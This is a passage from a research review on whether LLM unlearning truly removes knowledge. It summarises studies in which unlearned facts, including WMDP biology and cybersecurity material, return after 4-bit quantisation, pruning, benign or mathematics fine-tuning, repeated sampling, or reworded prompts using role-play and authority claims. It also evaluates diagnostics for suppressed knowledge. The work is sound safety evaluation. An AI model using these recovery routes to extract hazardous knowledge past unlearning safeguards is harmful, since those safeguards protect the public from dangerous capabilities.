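A method that resists fine-tuning under one set of training choices may fail under another. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult by adding noise to a model's harmful representations. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they fine-tuned the RepNoise model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original. A low score after retraining is convincing only if the testers have searched hard for a better attack.

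By 2026 some methods performed much better on the held-out test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first examined which changes retraining reverses in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many inputs share, and only slightly along the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the activations along the high-variance directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes along low-variance directions were more likely to last.

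Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the direction of the average activation and the highest-variance directions before computing the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the remaining directions. The best version on both WMDP datasets combined MCU with two earlier techniques. One trains parts of each layer to produce outputs unrelated to their old ones. The other, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), filters high-variance directions out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts for Llama 3.1 8B.

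| Dataset | Original (%) | RMU, unlearned (%) | RMU, retrained (%) | Combined method, unlearned (%) | Combined method, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

After correcting for guessing, RMU models regained 64 to 91 per cent of the original model's knowledge, while models trained with the combined method regained 4 to 20 per cent. The combined method barely reduced general ability, lowering MMLU scores from 65.1 per cent to between 63.8 and 64.7 per cent. The models had learned the unlearned facts in pretraining, so the explanation for the birthday result does not apply here.

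CIR accounts for most of the improvement. In biology, accuracy after retraining was 58.8 per cent with the output-changing technique alone. Adding MCU lowered it only to 57.5 per cent, while adding CIR lowered it to 29.7 per cent. Adding both lowered it to 26.4 per cent. MCU's contribution depends on how many directions it subtracts. With two, biology accuracy after retraining was 36.7 per cent, higher than the 29.7 per cent without MCU. With four or more, it stayed between 24 and 27 per cent.

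Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reached a similar result in *RepSelect* with a related method, which weakens the dominant directions in each weight update. They avoided benchmarks such as TOFU because of the birthday result, and kept the attacker's training data separate from the test data. They measured the average probability that a model gives to each token of a correct or harmful answer. Across three models and five datasets, the reduction in this probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with their method as with the best of five older methods. The multiples are large partly because all the methods had to meet a strict limit on side effects, and the older ones had little effect within it. In biology, for example, NPO and RMU hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B before reaching that limit.

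These results are strong evidence against the claim that unlearning pretrained facts always fails the held-out test. It is less clear whether the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss knowledge that a method hides separately for each fact, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. The new methods are designed to avoid the directions that many facts share and to concentrate on those specific to the forget set, so they could pass the test by hiding each fact separately.

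Some evidence suggests that the test can handle selective hiding. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. The first half must still have held the suppressed birthdays, since its weights had not changed. Suppression cut accuracy on these birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. But a model can learn to suppress a whole list of names through a shared mechanism, so this case is easier for the test than one in which each fact is blocked separately.

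Sondej and colleagues also tested an attack that uses knowledge of their method to restrict the retraining to the same directions. In biology on Llama 3.1 8B, the unlearned model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.017. Ordinary retraining raised this to 0.033, and the informed attack only to 0.023. This rules out one simple way round the defence. However, the attacker again trained on different facts from those in the test. If the method blocks each fact separately, the attack would fail even if all the knowledge were still in the weights.

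## Everyday changes to a model or its use that restore knowledge

Unlearned knowledge can return when nobody is trying to recover it. This can happen when a company compresses a model to save memory, a customer fine-tunes it for their own work, or a user asks the same question several times, although none of these gives the model the unlearned answers.

### Rounding and pruning weights

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a coarser grid so that they take up less memory. In its simplest form, rounding a block of weights to $N$ bits means

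$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the step between neighbouring grid points. Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.8, so the 4-bit step is 0.1. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.31 to 0.32, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. A move of 0.01 crosses a rounding boundary only about one time in ten. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.31875, so they stay distinct.

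In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. For unlearning, they used gradient ascent and NPO, alone and with two kinds of retain loss. With a retain loss, the unlearned models kept an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

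They also rounded the weights of a model that had never been exposed to the material, which makes the results much easier to interpret. The scores below are for the news articles and measure overlap with the correct text.

| Model | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4-bit | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Never exposed | 33.1 | 36.0 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
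| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 28.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

After rounding, the model trained with a retain loss scored 77 per cent of the way from the never-exposed model to the original on questions, and 41 per cent of the way on recitation. For the Harry Potter books the figures were 76 and 6 per cent, so rounding brought back facts about the books but little of their exact wording. Rounding did not restore the knowledge in the model trained with gradient ascent alone, but only because that training had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it should have kept.

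Rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights, so it cannot add information about the forgotten facts. If the rounded model reproduces more of them than a model never trained on those facts, the extra information must already have been in the unlearned model's weights.

Retain losses and small training steps both keep the unlearned weights close to the original ones. MUSE's peak learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is a thirtieth of the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues propose a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set. This reduces how much knowledge returns, but the results depend heavily on the settings.

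A later, small replication on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B also tried pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table gives the average probability of the right answer to questions about forgotten authors. This probability was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for a model never exposed to those authors. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
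|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

The replication has no figures for a pruned never-exposed model, but pruning is very unlikely to teach a model about invented authors. SimNPO held up best at 4 bits, and it had also changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods had. Pruning 20 per cent of the weights raised the general ability of the gradient-ascent model from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the never-exposed model's 0.648, so a developer who checked only general ability would have thought the pruned version was an improvement.

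Rounding a model's weights doesn't always restore knowledge. In a 2025 test on Yi-6B, a small open model, rounding to 4 bits restored none. The knowledge may have been removed, or it may have been suppressed by weight changes large enough to remain after rounding.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text related to the forgotten material that did not contain the answers. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge. After fine-tuning on these, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. The average rating for a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

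This rating probably overstates how much knowledge was recovered. It is based partly on relevance, so an unlearned model that writes gibberish scores about 1 regardless of what knowledge remains in its weights. Fine-tuning on any fluent text might make the model's writing coherent again and raise its score, even if it restored no knowledge. The experiment can't measure the size of this effect because it didn't include a model that was never exposed to the knowledge.

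Hu and colleagues' tests with exact names are more convincing. After unlearning, Llama 2 7B answered "Emily" when asked which Harry Potter character campaigns for house-elves. They then fine-tuned it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence with the word "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger". Such attacks recovered the missing name more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, but less often after longer unlearning.

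A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how training on one text can bring back knowledge of another. They taught Llama 2 7B lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". After 17 training steps, "Mark" came back in every test if the pair had originally appeared seven times, but it never came back if the pair had appeared once. Fine-tuning on English women's names restored the pair 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for gibberish. They conclude that relearning works better when the new text is more closely related to the old.

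Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic when fine-tuning restores knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, the fine-tuning texts closest in topic restored the most. But the text collections differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every collection and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of a closer topic disappeared. Even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about the characters did.

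They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of question structure. To answer the target questions, the model had to give an author's full name from a birthplace and birth date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained full-name questions about different authors, whom the model was still supposed to know. Fine-tuning on the different authors restored the forgotten names more often under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while fine-tuning on the same authors restored none.

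The set that worked does not contain the authors' names, although the set about the same authors does, so re-teaching cannot explain the result. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is ...") and had affected the names less. Training on the same phrasing about other people restored the phrasing, and the model then produced the names again.

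They suggest rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that training has to act on the names. After 50 steps of unlearning on reworded questions, the names did not return. However, TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, which favours both the explanation and the remedy. WMDP is a weak test of the idea because the fine-tuning texts differ little in how closely their structure matches the target questions, with average similarities between 0.18 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

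### School mathematics and recovered answers

Fine-tuning on text even less related to the subject can also restore knowledge. In a 2026 experiment on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, each made with a different method, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised WMDP biology scores for five versions without a comparable rise in general ability. The RMU version went from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, close to the original model's 73.2, and the NPO version from 26.8 to 49.3. The sixth version, made by gradient ascent with a retain loss, also gained 28 points in biology, but its score on the general exam MMLU rose from 25 to 55 per cent, so fine-tuning may simply have repaired a broken model.

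Multiple-choice scores can also rise without the model becoming able to explain its answers. The same project examined answers that two models, trained with RMU or a variant of it, regained after their activations were edited. The models' written reasoning supported only 40 to 47 per cent of these answers and contradicted or failed to support the rest. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

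For comparison, among questions that the same models had never stopped answering correctly, 60 to 63 per cent of the answers looked genuine. Much of the poor reasoning therefore came from the damage done by unlearning, and the recovered answers were about two-thirds to four-fifths as likely to look genuine as those that had been correct all along. The samples were small, but Hu and colleagues found a similar gap. Relearning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

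### Asking many times

Changing how a model is used can restore knowledge even if the weights stay the same. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Many deployed systems instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a forgotten answer has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 128 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or 72 per cent.

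Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right],$$

where $S_j$ scores how fully the $j$th answer reveals the forgotten fact, from 0 to 1. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of these leak the fact, the chance that a random group of $k$ includes a leak is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

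The table shows results on TOFU for Llama 3.2 1B. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never exposed | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
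| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 to 0.745 with 128 attempts, but the never-exposed model's score rises almost as much, presumably because many of the answers are easy to guess in that many attempts. On a scale where the never-exposed model is 0 per cent and the original model is 100 per cent, NPO rises only from 31 to 47 per cent. Repeated sampling does reveal more of what NPO left behind, but far less than one would infer from the raw scores. BLUR-NPO scores below the never-exposed model at both the lowest and highest number of attempts, so these scores are no evidence that it retained anything.

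RULE's near-zero score is not clear evidence of removal either. A model that had never seen the facts would guess many of them correctly in 128 attempts. A model that scores 0.041 must be avoiding the right answers or not answering, and either may require it to recognise what it was supposed to forget.

Guessing matters even more on multiple-choice tests, because 16 random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

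Leakage on TOFU depended mostly on a setting called top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. With top-p at 0.2, leakage barely grew with the number of attempts, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. A company that serves a model through an interface can fix top-p at a low value, but anyone with the weights can change it.

### Asking in other ways

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, which Microsoft publicised in November 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried to recover forgotten knowledge by changing only the wording of the questions. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the TOFU authors, then used each of four methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model wrote prompts of eight general kinds, including role-play, claims of authority and requests to complete a text, and revised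 those that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

The success rate was 87.5 per cent for the model before unlearning, 72.8 per cent after unlearning with NPO, 74.7 with SimNPO, 75.3 with AltPO (another relative of NPO) and 84.3 with RMU. But only about 3 per cent of responses leaked when the researchers simply translated the questions into seven other languages.

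Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are not comparable. They scored the translated questions by word overlap with a reference answer, which could miss a correct answer in another script if the reference was in English. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. It is also unclear how much the prompting strategies added, since direct questions succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, as often as role-play did.

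The high success rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers did not test the same prompts on a model that had never been exposed to the facts. Their leading example of recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. The judge was also wrong on three of the ten responses that one of the researchers checked by hand. It gave a score of 0.739 to a response that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the reference answer was a florist and a game developer.

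Some of the recovery is certainly real, because one NPO model reproduced a 27-word answer about an author's style word for word, which no model could do by guessing. The study shows that prompts alone can extract unlearned facts from these models, but 84 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many.

### Testing more than one version

Testing a model at full precision with greedy decoding provides evidence only about that model used in that way. If the developer releases the weights, other people will round them to lower precision, fine-tune them and sample from the model with other settings. If any of those versions produces the knowledge, that refutes the claim that it is gone, provided that a model never exposed to the knowledge does not also produce it after the same treatment. Where no such model exists, as with WMDP, applying the same change to the original model at least shows how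 much of a rise in score comes from the change itself.

Rounding and pruning need no training, so a developer can easily test every common format. Each format needs its own test because a model that passes at 8 bits may fail at 4. A developer can't test fine-tuning on every harmless text a customer might use, but the TOFU results suggest including some texts with the same sentence structure as the forget set. A developer who keeps the weights private can instead test the deployed version and repeat the tests whenever its precision, training or sampling settings change.

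## Testing the tests on models whose knowledge is known

Two reasonable internal measures can rank the same unlearning methods in opposite orders, as J-Access and residual knowledge did with RMU and NPO. Researchers can find out which measures to trust by testing them on models whose knowledge they control. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar text without those facts. They checked how well 12 measures, all based on a model's outputs, distinguished the two groups. TOFU's truth ratio did best, and the probability of a reworded answer did worst.

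Neither group included the difficult case, a model that stores the facts but does not express them. Arsalan Kaleem built such models for *Compared to What?*, published on 24 November 2026.

### Present, absent and suppressed models

Kaleem used two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million). The forget set gives the birth cities of 48 invented people, and each city's name is a single token. Other invented people serve as controls because no model learns anything about them.

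The present model learned the forget set and the retain set by fine-tuning. The absent model went through the same fine-tuning without the forget set, so it was never exposed to that material. Kaleem trained the absent model with three random seeds to see how much chance alone changes the results.

The suppressed models start as copies of the present model. Kaleem froze their lower layers and applied NPO to the rest until the models stopped giving the right cities. The frozen layers compute exactly the same activations on every question as they did before unlearning, so a probe can still read anything there that it could read before. One version of GPT-2 has nine of its 12 layers frozen and another has 11. The Qwen3 versions have 21 and 27 of 28 layers frozen. Deeb and Roger used the same idea when they suppressed a model's knowledge of birthdays by training only its second half.

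### A matched level of forgetting

Stronger unlearning usually brings more forgetting and more damage, so comparing a lightly unlearned model with a heavily unlearned one would confuse the two. Kaleem therefore required every unlearned model to meet three conditions:

- It gets at most 15 per cent of the forgotten cities right. Guessing would get about 3 per cent for GPT-2, which chooses among 30 cities, and 8 per cent for Qwen3, which chooses among 12.
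- It keeps at least 80 per cent of the present model's accuracy on the retain set.
- Its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, is at most 1.2 times the present model's. This allows the loss to rise by about 0.18 nats.

Few methods met all three. Gradient ascent with a retain loss could not make either model forget the cities without exceeding the perplexity limit. NPO succeeded on GPT-2 with two seeds. On Qwen3, it succeeded only with a lucky seed or a looser limit of 1.35, which Kaleem chose after the first run.

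RMU never met the conditions on GPT-2. In the first attempt, nearly all of the training went into changing the activations of the first token, which in GPT-2 are about 35 times as large as the others, and the model still answered every question. In later attempts, scrambling one set of questions also scrambled the other, because the forgotten and retained questions share their wording. Kaleem then restricted the scrambling to the last token of the question and the answer. That version only just met the conditions on Qwen3, and it differs from the RMU that Li and colleagues released.

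In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, a software error made facts that a model knew look absent. GPT-2 read questions at the wrong positions whenever the program padded them to equal length. One correct answer had a probability of 99.9 per cent when the model read the question alone and 2 per cent in a padded batch. The present model seemed to know only 38 per cent of the forget set, although it knew all of it. Kaleem corrected the error and selected all the models again.

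### Telling suppressed facts from absent ones

Each diagnostic gives every forgotten person a score, and a higher score means more sign of the fact. Kaleem compared the scores from a suppressed model with those from the absent model using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In plain words, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the suppressed model than a randomly chosen person does in the absent one, counting ties as half:

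$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{suppressed} > s_{absent}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{suppressed} = s_{absent}).$$

A value of 0.5 means the diagnostic does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the models perfectly. The diagnostics scored near 0.5 when comparing absent models trained with different seeds, so they do not raise a false alarm merely because two training runs differ.

Behavioural tests gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. With 48 people in each group, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.06, so these values are consistent with chance. Linear probes, the logit lens and relearning scored between 0.65, about two and a half standard errors above chance, and 1.00, which is perfect separation.

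This is good evidence that behavioural tests alone can miss stored facts. It is weaker evidence that probes find hidden knowledge in general, because a probe placed in a frozen layer of a suppressed model receives the same activations as in the present model and could hardly fail. Kaleem acknowledges that the study covers only one way of hiding knowledge, and a method that changes the lower layers could hide it differently.

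The logit lens also benefits from the frozen layers, because it needs activations in their usual format. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, describe a case where it fails. They ran the original model on a question and replaced its activations at one layer with those of another model. If the original model's remaining layers can still produce the answer, the replaced activations must carry useful information. Let $\Delta_{absent}$ be the fall in the answer's log-probability when the replacements come from a never-exposed model, and $\Delta_{unlearned}$ the fall when they come from the unlearned one. The ratio

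$$\frac{\Delta_{unlearned}}{\Delta_{absent}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, measures how much that layer has lost. Their overall score averages this over the layers where the never-exposed model's activations make a clear difference, giving more weight to larger differences.

In one example, a model trained to say "I don't know" no longer gave the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, activations from the never-exposed model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 nats, but those from the unlearned model lowered it by only 0.30, so most of the information was still there. The logit lens gave the opposite result: the fall was 2.47 for the unlearned model and 0.93 for the never-exposed one. Because the ratio of these falls was capped at 1, this counted as complete erasure. But it is suspicious for an answer to look much less likely than it does in a model that never learned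 it.

Lee, Kim and Jo also tested 20 measures on 60 models, 30 that had a set of TOFU facts and 30 that did not. Their own measure had an AUROC of 0.971, the logit lens 0.927 and CKA 0.648. Kaleem's statement that nobody had checked internal diagnostics against known cases is therefore too strong. However, these models again included none with suppressed facts. CKA's low score is further reason not to treat distance from a retrained model as a measure of retained knowledge.

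### When probes and relearning disagree

After checking the diagnostics on the reference models, Kaleem applied them to ordinary unlearning. To put different diagnostics on one scale, the study places each result between the absent and present models:

$$\text{position} = \frac{s - s_{absent}}{s_{present} - s_{absent}}.$$

The scale runs from 0, where the model looks as if it was never taught the facts, to 1, where it looks as if it still has all of them.

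For NPO and RMU on Qwen3, linear probes gave positions near 0, but relearning put the NPO models at 0.70 to 0.84 and the RMU model at 3.2. The two tests conflicted in the same way for NPO on GPT-2. Linear probes could not find the facts in these models, yet a little training restored them much faster than it taught them to a model that had never seen them.

Deeb and Roger found that simple counts of relearning steps lack a baseline, and the comparison with an absent model supplies one. If the training data itself taught the cities, the absent model would learn them too, and the position would stay near 0.

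The RMU position of 3.2 calls for more caution because, as Kaleem warns, the scale becomes unstable when the two reference models are close together. If the present and absent models differ by only 0.05 on some measure of relearning, for example, a result 0.16 above the absent model gives a position of 3.2. That position cannot mean that the model has three times as much knowledge as the present model. The relearning comparison also used only one seed of the absent model, so nobody knows how much the baseline would vary between training runs. The NPO result is easier to interpret because it falls between the two reference models, but it has the same uncertain baseline.

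No direct replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest result is from Łucki and colleagues, who found that the logit lens and fine-tuning gave conflicting results after RMU in a much larger model, Zephyr-7B. The gap was smaller with NPO, where decoding answers with the logit lens gave at most 38.6 per cent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set raised the model's own accuracy to 47.4 per cent. Those experiments did not include a never-exposed model.

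Internal measures and relearning sometimes agree. Across the models that Song and colleagues tested, those with a stronger internal trace recovered faster. A different internal measure might have found something in Kaleem's NPO models. On Lee, Kim and Jo's measure, a score of 1 means that a model has lost as much as a never-exposed model would lack, and a threshold of 0.77 best separated their two groups. The NPO model with the best results on the usual tests scored only 0.62, so its activations still carried usable information. The conflict in Kaleem's results may therefore partly reflect the limits of linear probes, but Lee, Kim and Jo used different models and facts, and nobody has tried their measure on Kaleem's models.

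The conflict does rule out chance-level probe accuracy as a criterion for stopping unlearning. NPO would meet that criterion on both of Kaleem's models while the facts remained easy to relearn.

### Answers less probable than in a never-taught model

A model that never learned where someone was born still gives every plausible city some probability. If it chose evenly among 12 cities, the right one would have a log-probability of about −2.5. If an unlearning method only lowers the right answer's probability, nothing makes it stop at this level. NPO lowers the probability less strongly as the answer becomes less probable, but it never starts raising it.

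Kaleem therefore compared the log-probability of the right city in each unlearned model with its log-probability in the absent model. The first column of figures below shows the average drop in nats for the control people, which measures general damage, and the second shows the additional drop in nats for the forgotten people.

| Model | Fall for control people | Additional fall for forgotten people | Total |
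|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 layers frozen | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, 9 layers frozen | 10.0 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 23.7–26.5 |
| Qwen3, 27 layers frozen (two runs) | 20.6–21.4 | 38.8–39.4 | 59.4–60.8 |
| Qwen3, 21 layers frozen | 13.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

Even for RMU, which had the smallest total, the right answer is about 2,400 times less probable than in the absent model. The signal identified every unlearned model, including those in which probes found nothing, and measuring it requires only the model's output probabilities.

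The control people matter because NPO on GPT-2 lowered the right city's probability for everyone. About two-thirds of the total fall also occurred for people no model had learned about. But the additional fall for forgotten people was clearly above zero in every case, so the models treat the forgotten people's names differently.

This over-suppression shows that a model has been through unlearning, but not that it retains the answer. A model that outputs gibberish after every forgotten name would also give the right city a tiny probability. Comparing the right city with wrong cities for the same person would help, because a model that suppresses the right city in particular must have some information about which city is right. The study also had no unlearned model known to have lost the facts completely, so it doesn't show that the signal would be absent after successful unlearning.

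Other work finds the same pattern, though not everywhere. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found that gradient ascent and NPO push forgotten facts below their level in a retrained model. Kaleem cites a gap of 2.8 nats from this paper, but that gap is in loss and indicates leftover knowledge. In image classifiers, *FaLW* (2026) reports that unlearning with SALUN gives forgotten images consistently lower probabilities than a retrained network does.

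The MUSE results depend on the retain loss and on the text. Shi, Lee and colleagues give a leakage score of zero when an attacker can tell forgotten text from unseen text no better than they could with a retrained model. A negative score means the forgotten text is still too probable, and a positive score means it has become too improbable. On news articles, NPO scored 105.8 with ordinary training on the retain set, but −95.8 with a loss that kept its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. On the Harry Potter books, every version of NPO and gradient ascent had a negative score. A test that detects only over-suppression would miss those failures.

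Over-suppression is a failure in itself for privacy, because it reveals what someone asked a company to delete. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this the Streisand effect. Over-suppression matters less for hazardous knowledge, since an answer the model almost never gives doesn't immediately help anyone.

The signal also requires the right answer and a matched never-exposed model. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues tested what an outsider can learn without the answer. They made models forget a single question-and-answer pair, then tried to pick the forgotten question out of five. When they chose the question with the highest loss, they were right 19.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 99 per cent of the time when they had access to the weights, including the small set of added weights that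 unlearning had trained. To do this, they compared how strongly each question would change those added weights and the rest of the model.

Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning is easier than confirming that the knowledge is gone. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers that recognised unlearned models with over 90 per cent accuracy, even from responses to prompts unrelated to the targeted knowledge. An outside auditor could use such a classifier to check whether a developer has applied unlearning, but not whether the unlearning removed the knowledge.

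### How LEACE exposed a faulty drift test

The unpublished version of the study also used a rule based on how far activations move. It counted a change as specific to the forget set only if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far from the present model's on forgotten people as on control people. Kaleem tested the rule on cases with a known answer and found that it produced both false positives and false negatives.

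One of these cases used LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could detect about the cities in the present model's activations. On GPT-2, the drift ratio after this erasure was between 1.08 and 1.40, so the rule rejected a known removal at every layer. On Qwen3, the erasure passed only in the later layers. The absent version of GPT-2 also failed, with ratios of 1.02 to 1.26, even though it is the standard unlearning is meant to match.

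The rule also accepted models it should have rejected. The suppressed Qwen3 model with 27 frozen layers passed at its last layer with a ratio of 1.60, although it still held the facts. RMU passed easily, at 2.9 to 3.4, because it works by moving activations a long way. NPO on Qwen3 failed, at 1.04 to 1.24, although its probe results were at the absent model's level. The distance activations move is a poor guide to what they still contain, because a small edit can remove all the linear information about a fact and a large one can leave that information recoverable.

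After the LEACE erasure, probes scored exactly zero, worse than guessing. This probably has the same ordinary explanation as the reversed probe after Probe-Geometry Alignment, because Kaleem fitted the eraser to the same people used to test the probe. LEACE's mathematical guarantee does not depend on that score, so the score does not weaken the case against the drift rule.

### Small models and invented facts

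Real hazardous knowledge differs from these birth cities in several ways. A city is a single token, while instructions for a laboratory procedure have many steps. The models also learned the cities in a few passes of fine-tuning, and fine-tuned facts are often easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining.

Rupa and Andy found that a probe trained on text memorised in pretraining can also fail on text memorised in fine-tuning. They trained a probe on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model until it had memorised a new text. On the new text, the probe scored 0.500, which is chance, at six of seven depths and 0.521 at the other. The model was very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a probe which works on invented facts will work on natural ones.

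Larger tests of this kind are expensive because they need models that were never exposed to the knowledge being tested. *The Geometry of Ignorance* avoids needing such models by comparing facts instead. It tests ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 96 questions about Harry Potter, which they all learned about in training, and 100 about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, who were not in their training data.

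All nine of its internal measures separated the two sets of questions. But the sets also differ in subject and style, so a measure could separate them without detecting knowledge. Questions about Star Wars gave similar results, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to Harry Potter, but Star Wars is also famous fiction. Kaleem's design keeps the questions the same and changes only the training, so differences in subject cannot explain its results.

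## How fast models learn what they were never shown

Measuring how fast a model learns a real subject from nothing requires a model trained from scratch on data that omits the subject. Several groups have trained such models, mainly because they expected filtering pretraining data to be a more robust safeguard than unlearning. These models also provide the baseline that most relearning tests on hazardous knowledge lack.

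### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model saw all the text. For the others, the researchers filtered out documents on the topics that WMDP's biology questions cover. The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of scientific papers on those topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
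2. A small classifier scores the remaining documents, and the program discards those likely to contain the target knowledge.

The two stages together use less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model. The strongest filter skips the second stage and discards every document that the word list flags, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training run. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98 per cent of its targets, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets. The strongest filter therefore also removed a good deal of ordinary biology from the training data.

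On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent and the strongly filtered one 39.9 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Much of the margin over guessing comes from the test itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all got 405 of the questions right from the options alone. On the other 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent and the strongly filtered one 34.7 per cent. The filtered models fell to chance when they were scored on the probability they gave each answer, without seeing the options side by side.

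So a model that knows little about the subject can score 40 per cent on WMDP biology. Zephyr-7B scored only about 30 per cent after unlearning with RMU. The two models differ in many other ways, but the lower score suggests that RMU also damaged Zephyr-7B's ability to rule out implausible options, as over-suppression would.

To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers on the filtered topics, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The papers included sources for the WMDP questions, so the training data suited the test very well. A few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier safeguards, but the filtered models were still resistant after far more training.

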